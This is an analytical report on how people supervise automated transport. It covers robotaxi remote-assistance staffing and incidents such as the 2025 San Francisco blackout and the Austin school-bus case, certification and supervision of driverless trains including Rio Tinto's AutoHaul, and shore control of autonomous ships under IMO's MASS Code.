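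Network delay is a small part of the problem. A signal's round trip to the Philippines takes about 0.2 seconds longer than one to Michigan, which makes little difference to an assistant who needs several seconds to take in the scene, or to a car that is standing still. Markey's office considers the extra delay a serious risk, but acknowledges that no research has identified a delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

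In a study of remote driving that Markey's office cites, Neumeier and colleagues (2019) had 28 people drive in a simulator with different delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make them drive worse. A car at 30 mph travels 4 metres in that time, so a remote driver is always reacting to where the car was. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph it travels 1.3 metres, which is tolerable for someone edging a car out of a junction.

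Besides dealing with delay, remote drivers lack the sounds of the street and the physical feel of the car's movements, people who work on remote operation told Tener and Lanir (2022).

None of these studies measured how long assistants take to correctly answer a question about an unfamiliar street, or how often they get it wrong. The companies could work this out from their own records. Waymo, for example, assesses its assistants on accuracy and speed, but did not include the results in its letter.

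### How many staff a fleet needs

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its vehicles request help, so the request rate and answer time in this example are assumed. If each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles sends one request every two hours and each answer takes one minute, 25 requests arrive each minute and, on average, 25 of the 70 remote staff are busy.

*Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire et al., 2020) treats staffing a remote centre as a queueing problem, much like staffing a call centre. If requests arrive at random and independently, exactly 25 staff would not be enough, because a backlog from a busy minute would never reliably clear. By Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues, about a quarter of requests would have to wait with 30 staff, about 4% with 35, and hardly any with 70.

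A common rule of thumb sets the number of staff needed at the average number busy plus twice the square root of that average. For an average of 25, this gives 35. A fleet ten times as large would keep 250 staff busy and need about 282, which is only eight times as many staff. This gives operators a strong commercial reason to put all their staff in one pool. By the same rule, a pool of 70 would seem twice as large as the smaller fleet needs.

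The saving disappears when requests are not independent. Suppose something happens across the whole fleet and requests rise tenfold, to 250 a minute. The staff can answer 70 a minute, so the backlog starts to grow by about 180 a minute. The growth then slows because waiting cars don't send new requests.

| Minutes since the surge began | Vehicles waiting or being helped | Wait for a new request |
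|---|---|---|
| 5 | 740 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 1,220 | 16 minutes |
| 20 | 1,750 | 24 minutes |
| 30 | 1,980 | 27 minutes |
| Eventually | 2,160 | 30 minutes |

Eventually 840 vehicles are moving and the rest are waiting, even though nobody has made a mistake and each request still takes a minute to answer. If requests then returned to their normal rate, the staff would need almost 40 minutes to clear the queue.

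The 70 staff can cope with 2.8 times the normal number of requests, and beyond that the queue grows. In a tenfold surge, more than 1,300 vehicles would still be stuck even if staff took only 30 seconds per answer. Zoox has a better remedy. It monitors how busy its staff are and, if they are too busy, can call in more people, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service.

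The example assumes that a car can't solve its problem while it waits. If most cars can, as Waymo says its cars can, many requests drop out of the queue and the surge does far less harm. A surge is therefore most dangerous when it involves questions that a car must not settle by itself.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

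For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day, a total that it says includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

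*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the account of the city's emergency services. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance on its way to a call by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine heading for a burning building. Seven reports concerned Waymo cars obstructing public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

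Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

It is unclear why Waymo's staff fell so far behind. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute if spread evenly over 11 hours. If every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, 11 people could have kept up on average. The requests must therefore have bunched together, taken much longer than usual, or gone to the few staff certified to answer them. The sun set just before 5 pm, and darkness may have made the junctions harder for the software to judge, but Waymo does not give this as a cause.

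Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is fair, but the queue formed because the software was designed to request confirmation from staff. Waymo says it introduced these requests as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars, and is now adapting them to its present scale. Requests that take a few minutes of staff time a day in a small fleet can overwhelm the staff of a large one.

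Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In the example above, more than 1,200 cars are stuck after ten minutes, so such an alert is useful only if someone acts on it almost at once. Waymo can also now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. Little is lost if the cars judge dark junctions well, as the 7,000 crossings suggest, but if they sometimes judge them badly, staff will be less likely to catch the mistakes.

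Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A queue takes time to clear, and some of the cars were blocking each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, writes for Stanford CIS that freeing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that both sides agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars. The city's supervisors doubted that Waymo's promised changes would be enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*

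### When the advice is wrong

When remote staff are slow to answer, the car is left standing in the road, but a wrong answer can send it somewhere dangerous. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard met a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

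The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo waited, four other vehicles drove past the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out and the car behind followed, but nobody was hurt.

In this case the software behaved correctly until a remote assistant wrongly corrected it. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence could explain the mistake. Neither seems likely, since the assistant worked in the United States and both the car and the bus were stationary. The assistant may have misread the picture or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus's lights were off. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

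All seven companies told Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice, but the Austin case shows the limit of that protection. The software can check a suggested path against its sensor data, so it can reject one that would hit a cyclist. In Austin, it had presumably requested help because it could not interpret the bus's lights, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The road past the bus was clear, and the reason to wait was a traffic law that exists in case a child runs out.

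A remote worker had made a similar mistake about right of way in San Francisco in early 2024. Brad Templeton reported in Forbes that a Waymo went through a red light after the worker gave it a wrong instruction, and that a moped rider lost control and fell.

Even a low error rate regularly produces such mistakes. In the queueing example, 3,000 vehicles send 36,000 requests a day. If assistants get one answer in a thousand wrong, they give 36 wrong answers a day. Most would probably do no harm, because the question was trivial or the software caught the error.

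A company could add a check for risky answers, such as requiring two assistants to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. Waiting a minute beside an empty parked bus does very little harm. As with a second person answering an alarm, the gain would be limited, because both assistants would be looking at the same pictures. The check would also double the work for that type of question, and managers at a centre that is already behind would be tempted to drop it.

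Remote advice explains only some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Austin's school district had reported several earlier incidents, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The incident with the assistant came a month later, and the district reported another incident two days after that. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American road-safety agency was investigating whether the recall had worked.

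### California's response times

California now requires companies that run driverless cars to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic message that marks out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it.

During the blackout, the average call to Waymo's hotline lasted five minutes, so many calls would almost certainly have broken the 30-second rule. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the same surge in requests that had slowed its responses to its cars, so the event that left cars in the road also delayed calls to have them removed. To meet the rule in an emergency, a company will need hotline staff whom a surge in requests from its fleet can't tie up.

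Answering a call promptly doesn't move the car, though. When the ambulance was delayed, city staff first called Waymo at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a team would arrive. From 2028, SB 1246 adds a duty to send a technician, which addresses this delay more directly.

An advantage of the two-minute rule is that the company can send one instruction to every car in the area, with no queue of individual requests. During the December fire, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm asking companies to avoid the area. A Waymo blocked the street anyway, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had until 5:34 to direct its cars away. But the deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and a car boxed in by traffic or other robotaxis can't follow that instruction.

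Besides deadlines, San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans that suit the size of their fleets. Companies would test these plans with the city in tabletop exercises and, if the city asks, on the road. An exercise could simulate a surge in requests, which would show how long the staff take to answer when hundreds of cars need them at once.

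## Supervising automated trains

Trains need less from a supervisor than cars do. Unlike a car, a train may move only as far as the signalling permits. Certified equipment enforces this permission, called a *movement authority*, and so prevents most collisions between trains without anyone watching. The supervisor is needed mainly for hazards this equipment can't detect, such as a van on a level crossing or a person on the track.

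### What certified train protection does

Suppose a train is approaching a section of track that another train occupies. The signalling authorises the approaching train to travel only as far as the last clear section. On board, *automatic train protection* (ATP) tracks the train's position and speed, and calculates the latest point at which it can brake and still stop within that limit. If the train doesn't slow down in time, ATP applies the brakes, whether a person or a computer is driving.

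A separate system, *automatic train operation* (ATO), can drive the train. It accelerates, holds speed and stops at platforms within the limits that ATP enforces. Filip (2022), in *Synergies between road and rail transport*, points out that ATP meets SIL 4, the strictest integrity level. Railways, unlike car makers, can therefore add automation to a safety layer that is already certified.

ATP takes account of trains, points and speed limits, but it can't detect a tree that has fallen across the line. On a fenced metro that rarely matters, because designers can list nearly all the hazards in advance and keep most of them off the track. According to Filip, this is why closed lines were automated first. On an open line, a person or a system has to watch the track ahead, and the candidate systems for doing this in place of the driver are mostly neural networks.

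### How far a train travels before it stops

Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so trains brake gently. A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) that slows at 0.7 m/s² needs 44.4² / (2 × 0.7), or about 1,410 metres, to stop. That takes 63 seconds. If an obstacle comes into view 500 metres ahead and the brakes apply fully at that instant, the speed at impact is:

√(44.4² − 2 × 0.7 × 500) ≈ 35.7 m/s, or 129 km/h

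The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, with the same braking rate and the same view of 500 metres.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Time left before braking must begin | Impact speed if braking begins at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 34 m | 67 seconds | No impact |
| 80 km/h | 353 m | 6.6 seconds | No impact |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | None | 73 km/h |
| 160 km/h | 1,411 m | None | 129 km/h |

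Above about 95 km/h, the train can't stop in 500 metres, however alert its supervisor is. At 160 km/h, braking still removes about a third of the train's energy before impact, and each second of hesitation adds roughly 3 km/h to the impact speed. The horn may do more good than the brakes, because a person walking on the track has about 11 seconds to step clear.

A supervisor can prevent the collision if the warning comes from something other than the train's camera. If a motorist phones to report a lorry stuck on a crossing while the train is still 5 km away, the controller has about 80 seconds to order a stop. After a collision, the controller has a similar amount of time to stop a train approaching on the next track before it hits the wreckage. A detector at the crossing can therefore give the controller far more time than a better camera on the train.

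### Which designs could pass certification

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska examined what it would take to certify a driverless train on Europe's existing open lines. They designed a controller on paper and checked each part against the European rail standards, then the learned parts against UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products. Their conclusions depend mostly on where a design uses machine learning.

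| Part of the design | Could it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Core that decides when to brake | Yes, under existing rail standards | Engineers can specify its behaviour completely in advance |
| Automatic driving (ATO) | Yes, at a lower integrity level | The protection system limits the harm it can do |
| Remote control as a fallback | Yes, by conventional means | The technology has existed for decades |
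| Learned obstacle detection on freight trains and metros | Yes, if UL 4600 supplements the rail standards | Two independent channels can check each other |
| Learned obstacle detection on high-speed trains | No | Experiments support it only up to 120 km/h |
| Trains that negotiate their own routes and revise their plans | Poor prospects | Their behaviour can change after approval |

In this design, the neural networks only detect what is ahead, and conventional software determines how the train responds. One channel might use a camera and the other radar, and a simple voting program compares their results. If both detect an obstacle but at different distances, the program passes on the shorter distance. If one channel reads a signal as "stop" and the other as "go", the train stops. If the channels keep disagreeing about whether there is an obstacle, the program reports a failure and the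 train leaves normal operation. Depending on the fault, it may continue slowly, or wait for someone to drive it remotely or for a driver to board.

The argument for certifying the detectors relies on the two channels failing independently, but dust, for example, could hide an obstacle from both. Haxthausen and colleagues therefore want evidence that the channels reach their answers for different reasons, such as one recognising a car's wheels and the other its radiator grille. They proposed statistical tests for this, but their analysis was a thought experiment without measured failure rates.

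They also treat false alarms as a nuisance that delays trains without endangering them. That seems to understate the risk if a remote supervisor has to clear the alarms, since someone who has dismissed 200 alarms caused by shadows may also dismiss one caused by a person.

A train travelling at the 120 km/h limit could not necessarily stop for whatever it detects, because at the braking rate used above it would need to detect an obstacle almost 800 metres ahead. A human driver often can't see that far either. If the rule requires only that automated trains be at least as safe as existing ones, the detector would have to match the driver, which is much easier than preventing every collision.

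Drivers notice changes in their train and the track, including the sound of a breaking rail. Haxthausen and colleagues left the software that would replace this awareness out of their evaluation. Nobody knows how much a driver's experience contributes to safety, so nobody can specify how good the software must be.

### Control rooms for fenced metros

The urban rail standard divides train operation into four functions, and *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) matches these to the equipment of a driverless metro. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. Intruder detectors, cameras and platform screen doors guard the track, and the screen doors also protect passengers getting on and off. Only the fourth function, managing disruption, is handled mainly by staff, who work in the control centre or can reach the train quickly.

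If a train door fails to close, for example, an operator can check the camera feed, talk to the passengers and send a technician. The train is stopped at a platform, so the operator has minutes to think.

### AutoHaul

The Pilbara ore trains described at the start run on AutoHaul, a system that the mining company Rio Tinto developed with the signalling supplier now called Hitachi Rail. The trains cross public roads, so Rio Tinto could not simply copy a metro system. According to the company, a controller in Perth, about 1,500 km away, sets the route and the computers do the rest.

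The division of labour in the table comes from Jackson's 2019 article in *Railway Gazette International* and from *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, an account by Yusuf, MacDonald and other engineers at the supplier.

| Event | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Train approaches a crossing | Switches on the crossing's cameras | Controllers can watch the crossing |
| Something blocks the crossing | Shortens the movement authority so that the train stops before it | Controllers can check the obstruction on camera |
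| Sensor on the train detects an impact | Stops the train | Controller reviews the video and decides whether the train may continue |
| Trackside detector finds equipment dragging under the train | Stops the train | Response team checks the train |
| Locomotive reports a fault | Sends an alarm, and stops the train if the fault is critical | Equipment specialists in Perth assess it and request repairs |

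Rio Tinto retrained some of its drivers for the response teams, which wait at points around the network. The teams make minor repairs and restart the automation, or drive the train back by hand. Drivers still handle trains in the ports and yards.

Hughes (2022), a Rio Tinto engineer, notes in *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* that a driver who sees a vehicle on a crossing tries to intervene but is "rarely successful". A loaded train weighs about 37,000 tonnes and takes more than 700 metres to stop. Rio Tinto therefore installed laser scanners at the crossings, which can report a stuck vehicle long before the train arrives. In one case, a truck stayed on a crossing too long, and the train stopped about 55 metres short of it.

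The scanners have to cope with dust, wildlife, low sun and reflections from the crossing's own barriers. They also can't prevent a collision if a vehicle drives onto the crossing just as the train reaches it. Hughes did not count the truck as a true success and wrote that the company had been fortunate not to need the system. By then AutoHaul trains had run more than 30 million km without drivers, but that record gives little evidence of how well the scanners would work in an emergency.

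TechCentral.ie's *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulator's go ahead* reports that the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) accredited the AutoHaul system in May 2018, after the trains had driven themselves for more than 3 million km with a driver aboard, ready to take over. ONRSR based its decision on the company's evidence that it could manage the risks, rather than waiting for statistical proof. Even without a single accident, 3 million km would show with 95% confidence only that accidents happen less than once per million km, and the driver would deserve some of the credit. Erskine and Milburn add that AutoHaul had not solved every problem of watching an open track.

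Rio Tinto has since worked on automating more of the tasks its drivers did. According to ONRSR, the company is developing track transponders that make a train sound its horn and flash its lights before it reaches a worksite. It has also studied using cameras and machine-learning software to tell people from animals and other obstructions.

#### A collision during a recovery

On 13 May 2024 an AutoHaul train broke down near Karratha and was hit by a train the company had sent to recover it. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports that the impact derailed 22 wagons. Nobody was hurt.

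The Mining and Energy Union, which represents the rail crews, believes that controllers sent an override called "On-Site" to the wrong train. It says Rio Tinto had introduced the override after an earlier collision to make recoveries safer. Rio Tinto defended its signalling and procedures as safe but reportedly suspended the override during the investigation (Trains, *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*, 2024). The company reported that nobody was near the scene, but the union said workers repairing the broken-down train had to flee.

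The union has an interest in the dispute, and its account of the cause is only an allegation. If it is right, people overrode the protection that normally keeps trains apart. Any railway needs to be able to bring a recovery train close to a disabled one, and a controller's mistake can do the most damage during that move. A second controller could confirm which train an override applies to, and a recovery train moving at walking pace could wait for that confirmation.

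### Trials on open lines in Europe

European railways have automated their trains more slowly than they planned. Erskine and Milburn reported in 2019 that Germany's Deutsche Bahn hoped to run fully autonomous trains by 2023 and the French national railway, SNCF, by 2025. Both dates passed without driverless trains in regular service on either country's main lines.

Hamburg's suburban railway began using trains that drive themselves in 2021, with a driver aboard. SNCF tested software that recognises trackside signals and locates the train. According to Haxthausen and colleagues, those tests ran at no more than 25 km/h under a human driver's supervision. At that speed the train can stop in 34 metres, so the driver has plenty of time to correct the software. The tests can show how often the software misreads a signal, but they are weak evidence about supervision at 160 km/h.

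In the experiments that Haxthausen and colleagues reviewed, no single type of sensor detected obstacles reliably enough to be used alone. Cameras are less reliable in low sun and fog, and other sensors have different weaknesses, so a train would need several types. Trains also need to detect objects much further away than cars do, which limits how much robotaxi technology railways can use.

SNCF and its partners drove a locomotive remotely near Paris in 2019, which showed that the link and the controls could work on the national network. At line speed, a remote driver would have the same short view ahead as a driver in the cab. At 160 km/h, a video delay of 0.3 seconds adds only 13 metres to the train's stopping distance of 1,410 metres.

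Remote driving is better used to rescue a train that has already stopped. A remote driver could bring it to the next station at 25 km/h. At that speed, it would travel only 2 metres during the same delay and could stop well within the camera's view. This could save passengers an hour's wait for a driver. However, the train's systems have to detect that it needs a remote driver, and the radio link has to work where the train stopped.

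### Devices that check whether the driver is awake

Trains have had *vigilance devices* for much longer than cars have had driver-monitoring cameras. The simplest is a "dead man's" pedal or handle, which applies the brakes if the driver releases it. But a driver who collapses can keep a pedal pressed down, so newer devices also require a regular response. Many count any use of the controls as a response and prompt the driver only when the controls haven't been used for a while.

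On German trains, the driver holds down a pedal or button and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If she doesn't, a light comes on. A buzzer follows after 2.5 seconds, and the brakes apply 2.5 seconds after that. A train at 160 km/h covers about 1,550 metres in those 35 seconds and another 1,410 while stopping. If the driver loses consciousness just after resetting the device, with her foot still on the pedal, the train travels nearly 3 km before it stops. (If her foot slips off, the device reacts much sooner.)

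The device shows only that the driver can still press a pedal, not that she is looking at the track or understands what she sees. With enough repetition, the response can become automatic. In *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated such a case on an ore railway belonging to BHP, another mining company. The driver was queuing to unload at Port Hedland in March 2024.

 

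The driver started the train at about 4:30 in the morning, intending to stop 200 metres behind the train in front. Over the next six minutes, the train crept forward more than 500 metres and hit the train in front. The ATSB found that the driver had responded to four prompts in that time with no awareness or memory of doing so. The driver had been under stress and sleeping badly. Having six minutes to intervene did not prevent the collision, although the train averaged only about 6 km/h and an attentive person could have stopped it at almost any point.

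Vigilance devices therefore detect a driver who has collapsed more reliably than one who is half asleep. Train protection partly compensates, since it can enforce a speed limit or a stop signal whatever state the driver is in. But it can't detect a person on the track. Avoiding that hazard requires the driver's attention, which vigilance devices don't measure. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would come closer to measuring it, with the limits already described for cars.

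### Does anyone need to be on board?

The strongest reason to keep an attendant on an automated passenger train is to help passengers after an unplanned stop. In July 2014, two breakdowns within a week halted Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain for hours, and some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the track. An attendant can explain the delay, keep people inside or lead them out if there is smoke. The attendant can also fix a jammed door or drive the train manually.

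On open lines, drivers have many duties besides driving. Erskine and Milburn's list includes dealing with trespassers, animals, floods and fires beside the track, and the British manual for train drivers runs to 948 pages. A driver who sees children near the line may be unable to stop, but can sound the horn and warn the signaller, who can slow the trains behind. A railway can also tell drivers about a new danger in the morning and expect them to look out for it that afternoon, while a neural network might need new data, retraining and another approval.

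On enclosed lines these duties mostly disappear. Fences and platform doors keep people off the track, and an attendant in the middle of the train wouldn't see a trespasser anyway. Operators can station staff along the line instead of on every train, and can add trains at short notice without finding crews. Erskine and Milburn cite operating cost savings of up to 30% on some driverless metros.

Staffing trains can also endanger the drivers. Jackson reports that AutoHaul's largest safety gain came from drivers no longer travelling by road to remote places to change shifts. A comparison that counted only collisions between trains and vehicles at crossings would leave out this benefit.

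The case against on-board staff is convincing for a metro whose stations are a kilometre apart, because someone can usually reach a stranded train on foot within about 15 minutes. It is much weaker for a regional train that could stand for an hour in a forest with 300 passengers aboard. If the regional train's automation could monitor the track as well as a driver does, the railway could leave the cab empty and keep an attendant on the train, as grade 3 allows. The attendant would need evacuation training and enough driver training to move the train slowly to the next station.

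## Supervising ships from shore

Two cargo ships heading straight for each other on the open sea at 12 knots each close at 24 knots, so detection at 6 nautical miles leaves 15 minutes before they meet. That is more than 300 times the 2.6 seconds that an attentive driver would have had in Tempe. A supervisor ashore could study the radar picture, ask a colleague and still act in time. Near the coast, however, there can be less than a minute to act, and ships respond slowly to any order.

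### Where the fifteen minutes go

Suppose a 150-metre ship travelling at 12 knots alters course by 30 degrees to avoid another ship, and takes a minute to settle on the new heading. It then moves away from its original track at about 3 m/s. Ninety seconds after the order to turn, it has shifted by about 90 metres, which is enough to miss the other ship but still far too close. To pass half a nautical mile away, it would need about six minutes.

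Stopping is even slower. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship up to 15 times its length to stop with its engines full astern, and very large ships may be allowed more. For the 150-metre ship, the limit is 2,250 metres, or 1.2 nautical miles.

The software and the operator also need time to work out where the other vessel is going. The international standard for ships' radar allows one minute to show the trend of a new target's movement and three minutes to predict its motion. A vessel that broadcasts its position and course by radio is easier to follow, but many small boats have no transmitter.

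The table shows how the time shrinks. The detection distances are illustrative, and the last column allows 90 seconds for the turn.

| Situation | Closing speed | Detected at | Time until they meet | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ships head-on, open sea | 24 knots | 6 nautical miles | 15 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| The same ships in heavy rain that hides the radar echo | 24 knots | 2 nautical miles | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
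| Small boat drifting ahead | 12 knots | 0.5 nautical miles | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Speedboat heading for the ship | 37 knots | 0.5 nautical miles | 49 seconds | None |
| Oncoming ship turns across the bow in a harbour channel | 16 knots | 300 metres | 36 seconds | None |

The ship reaches the drifting boat before the radar tracker has had the three minutes it needs. In the last two cases, only the other vessel can prevent a collision, although the ship could make it less severe by slowing down. In a channel, the nearest hazard may be the bank. If a ship at 8 knots swings 20 degrees off course with 50 metres of water beside it, it reaches the bank in about 35 seconds.

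The operator spends some of the time waiting for the other ship. When two ships cross, the collision rules generally require one to give way and the other to hold its course and speed at first. From the shore, software that is correctly holding its course looks the same as software that hasn't noticed the other ship. The operator has to check what the system has detected, because the ship's movements won't show until late whether it has noticed the other ship.

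### What the MASS Code requires of the master

Under the MASS Code, as given in IMO's committee report, automated ships have no privilege over conventional ships and must comply with the same international collision regulations. One of those regulations requires a lookout by sight and hearing. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether cameras and microphones can satisfy it, and the Code can't settle the question because it is voluntary.

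The Code supplements SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. It applies when a ship's flag state decides that following the existing rules would be impracticable or insufficient. Its provisions use "should" rather than "shall", so they bind an owner only if a flag state makes them a condition of approval. It does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft.

The Code always holds a human master responsible, but that person can change during a voyage, and command can even pass between control centres. A ship has only one master at a time, and a new master needs enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship before taking over.

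The master may work ashore only if the ship is empty. If there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be there too. Read literally, this means that two technicians who stay aboard to look after the engine need a master with them. It would also cover shipwrecked people whom an empty ship had picked up, which can't be what the drafters intended. (The Code does expect an empty ship to be able to shelter people it rescues and let them talk to the control centre.)

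This rule makes it harder to reduce a crew gradually. An owner who automates the bridge but keeps a few people on the ship for maintenance must still have a master aboard, and can move the master ashore only when everyone else has left.

Wherever they work, the people in charge should be able to understand what the system is reporting, check its decisions and override it simply. From shore, even an independent override depends on the data link. An override also can't make the ship turn any faster, so it is useful in the first three situations in the table but comes too late in the other two.

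The Code does not define "ample time", but its template for describing a ship's operations could help put a number on it. The template suggests limits on traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A flag state could go further and let a ship rely on a shore operator only in waters where encounters normally leave, say, five minutes to act. It could require people aboard in the harbour, as the mode of operation can change during a voyage. The master would also have to board, so the changeover would need to happen well before the ship reached busy waters.

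### Inside a remote operations centre

A remote operations centre needs some of the same things as a ship's bridge, including radar and camera pictures, charts, alarms and a radio. It also has to keep track of who is in control. Under the Code, two locations must never control the same ship at the same time, and displays both ashore and on board should show which one has control. Otherwise, an operator might order a turn and assume the ship was responding when someone at another desk was controlling it.

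One centre may operate several ships, but each ship needs its own document setting out the minimum number of qualified people required to run it safely. A master plan covers the watches and other duties across the centre, and every flag state involved must approve it. Neither the manning chapter nor the rules on these plans sets a maximum number of ships per operator or per master.

The rules on alarms cover cases where several ships need help. The system should raise no more than one alert for each situation if practicable, sort alerts by ship, and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to another desk. During an emergency, dedicated staff including the master should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency is over. If someone was watching three ships, a colleague therefore needs to be free to take the other two. Finding enough staff is harder if one event affects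 every ship at once, as the San Francisco blackout did with robotaxis. The Code classes any abnormal situation involving more than one ship as an alarm, but leaves it to the manning documents to require enough people to respond.

Under the Code, if nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should go off automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. When nobody is aboard, only the alarm at the control stations can alert anyone, so the second alarm helps only if it reaches someone who missed the first.

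### When the link to shore fails

A ship far from the coast usually depends on satellites for its link to the operator on shore. The delay is a minor problem, because two ships closing at 24 knots get about 12 metres closer for each second of delay, which is negligible when they are 6 nautical miles apart. Losing the link is much more serious, because the operator can then neither see the ship's surroundings nor use the override.

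The Code calls for a link that keeps its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls anyway, the most important data should go first, so a collision alarm would be sent before a routine engine report. Staff or software must monitor the link's quality. If the ship enters a fallback state, its engines and electrical systems must support that state without instructions from shore.

The ship should also raise an alert if it has left its approved conditions and can't enter a fallback state. Because operators won't receive that alert if the connection is broken, the Code requires them to know the connection's status, so that they can treat a lost connection as a warning. They could then contact nearby ships or the coastguard by other means.

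A working link can also be dangerous if an intruder has taken over the control centre. The Code calls for a separate mechanism to cut off a compromised centre, after which the ship enters a fallback state or another control location takes over. The risk of intrusion also limits how easy an override should be, because a command that takes effect immediately, with few checks, would help an intruder as much as it helps a legitimate operator in an emergency.

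The company must have contingency plans for when a fallback state no longer contains the problem. One option in shallow water is to anchor, and the Code requires anchoring equipment that can work automatically or by remote command in such cases.

### Experiments with shore operators

The most informative experiment on shore supervision tested windows that are closer to harbour conditions than to the open sea. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, put 32 people in charge of simulated vessels. Veitch's published dataset (2023) describes the vessels as autonomous ferries and the participants as expert navigators and video game players. The researchers varied five things:

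- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer
- whether they watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes before anything happened
- whether they supervised one vessel or three
- whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to act
- whether they had a decision support system

Each participant had to intervene twice. First, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The participant then had to notice a second event without help.

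People performed worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had less time, and when they didn't have the decision support system. Longer monitoring affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. Gamers and navigators both had useful skills, and neither group did better overall.

The result for three vessels matters most to shipping companies, because the economic case for control centres depends partly on sharing operators between ships. An operator can use up most of a 20-second window by looking at the wrong screen. On the open ocean, though, an operator could often deal with one ship before the next needed attention, so the result does not show that three ships are too many there.

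The findings on boredom are less reassuring than they look. Thirty minutes is short compared with the four-hour watches many ships' officers stand, and Mackworth's volunteers showed most of their decline after the first half-hour. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. The event they had to notice on their own always came second, so they had just dealt with one emergency and were probably more alert than someone who has watched an uneventful crossing for weeks.

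The MASS Code requires remote operators to have seafarers' qualifications, which may exclude capable people if gamers can do as well as navigators. But if the experiment's two groups were equal in size, it compared 16 gamers with 16 navigators, and a comparison that small reliably detects only large differences. A ferry emergency lasting 20 or 60 seconds also tests quick understanding and handling more than the knowledge an officer uses to plan a passage or judge what a fishing fleet will do.

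In another simulator study, seven navigators each supervised eight encounters. The ship warned them before a challenging situation and proposed an evasive manoeuvre, which was sometimes wrong or not the best available. The navigators had to intervene when necessary, and only then. Such a test can count needless interventions as well as missed ones, which most takeover experiments with drivers don't do. However, even if the navigators had made no mistakes in all 56 trials, this would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a mistake was below about 5%, and seven navigators are too few to represent the profession.

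### What the operator can't feel

Ships' officers talk about *ship sense*, the awareness they get from the motion of the deck, the vibration of the engine and the sound of the wind. An officer may feel the hull start to shudder in shallow water before looking at the depth reading. Yoshida and colleagues found in 2020 that navigators get most of their perceptual information from sight, followed by balance, temperature, sound and smell.

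An operator ashore loses most of the physical cues available on board. Lynch argues in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators will therefore depend more on the ship's technology. This makes their supervision less independent than it seems. An officer on the bridge who doubts the radar can look out of the window, but an operator in a control centre sees through the ship's own cameras, so a fault or a dirty lens may mislead both the operator and the software.

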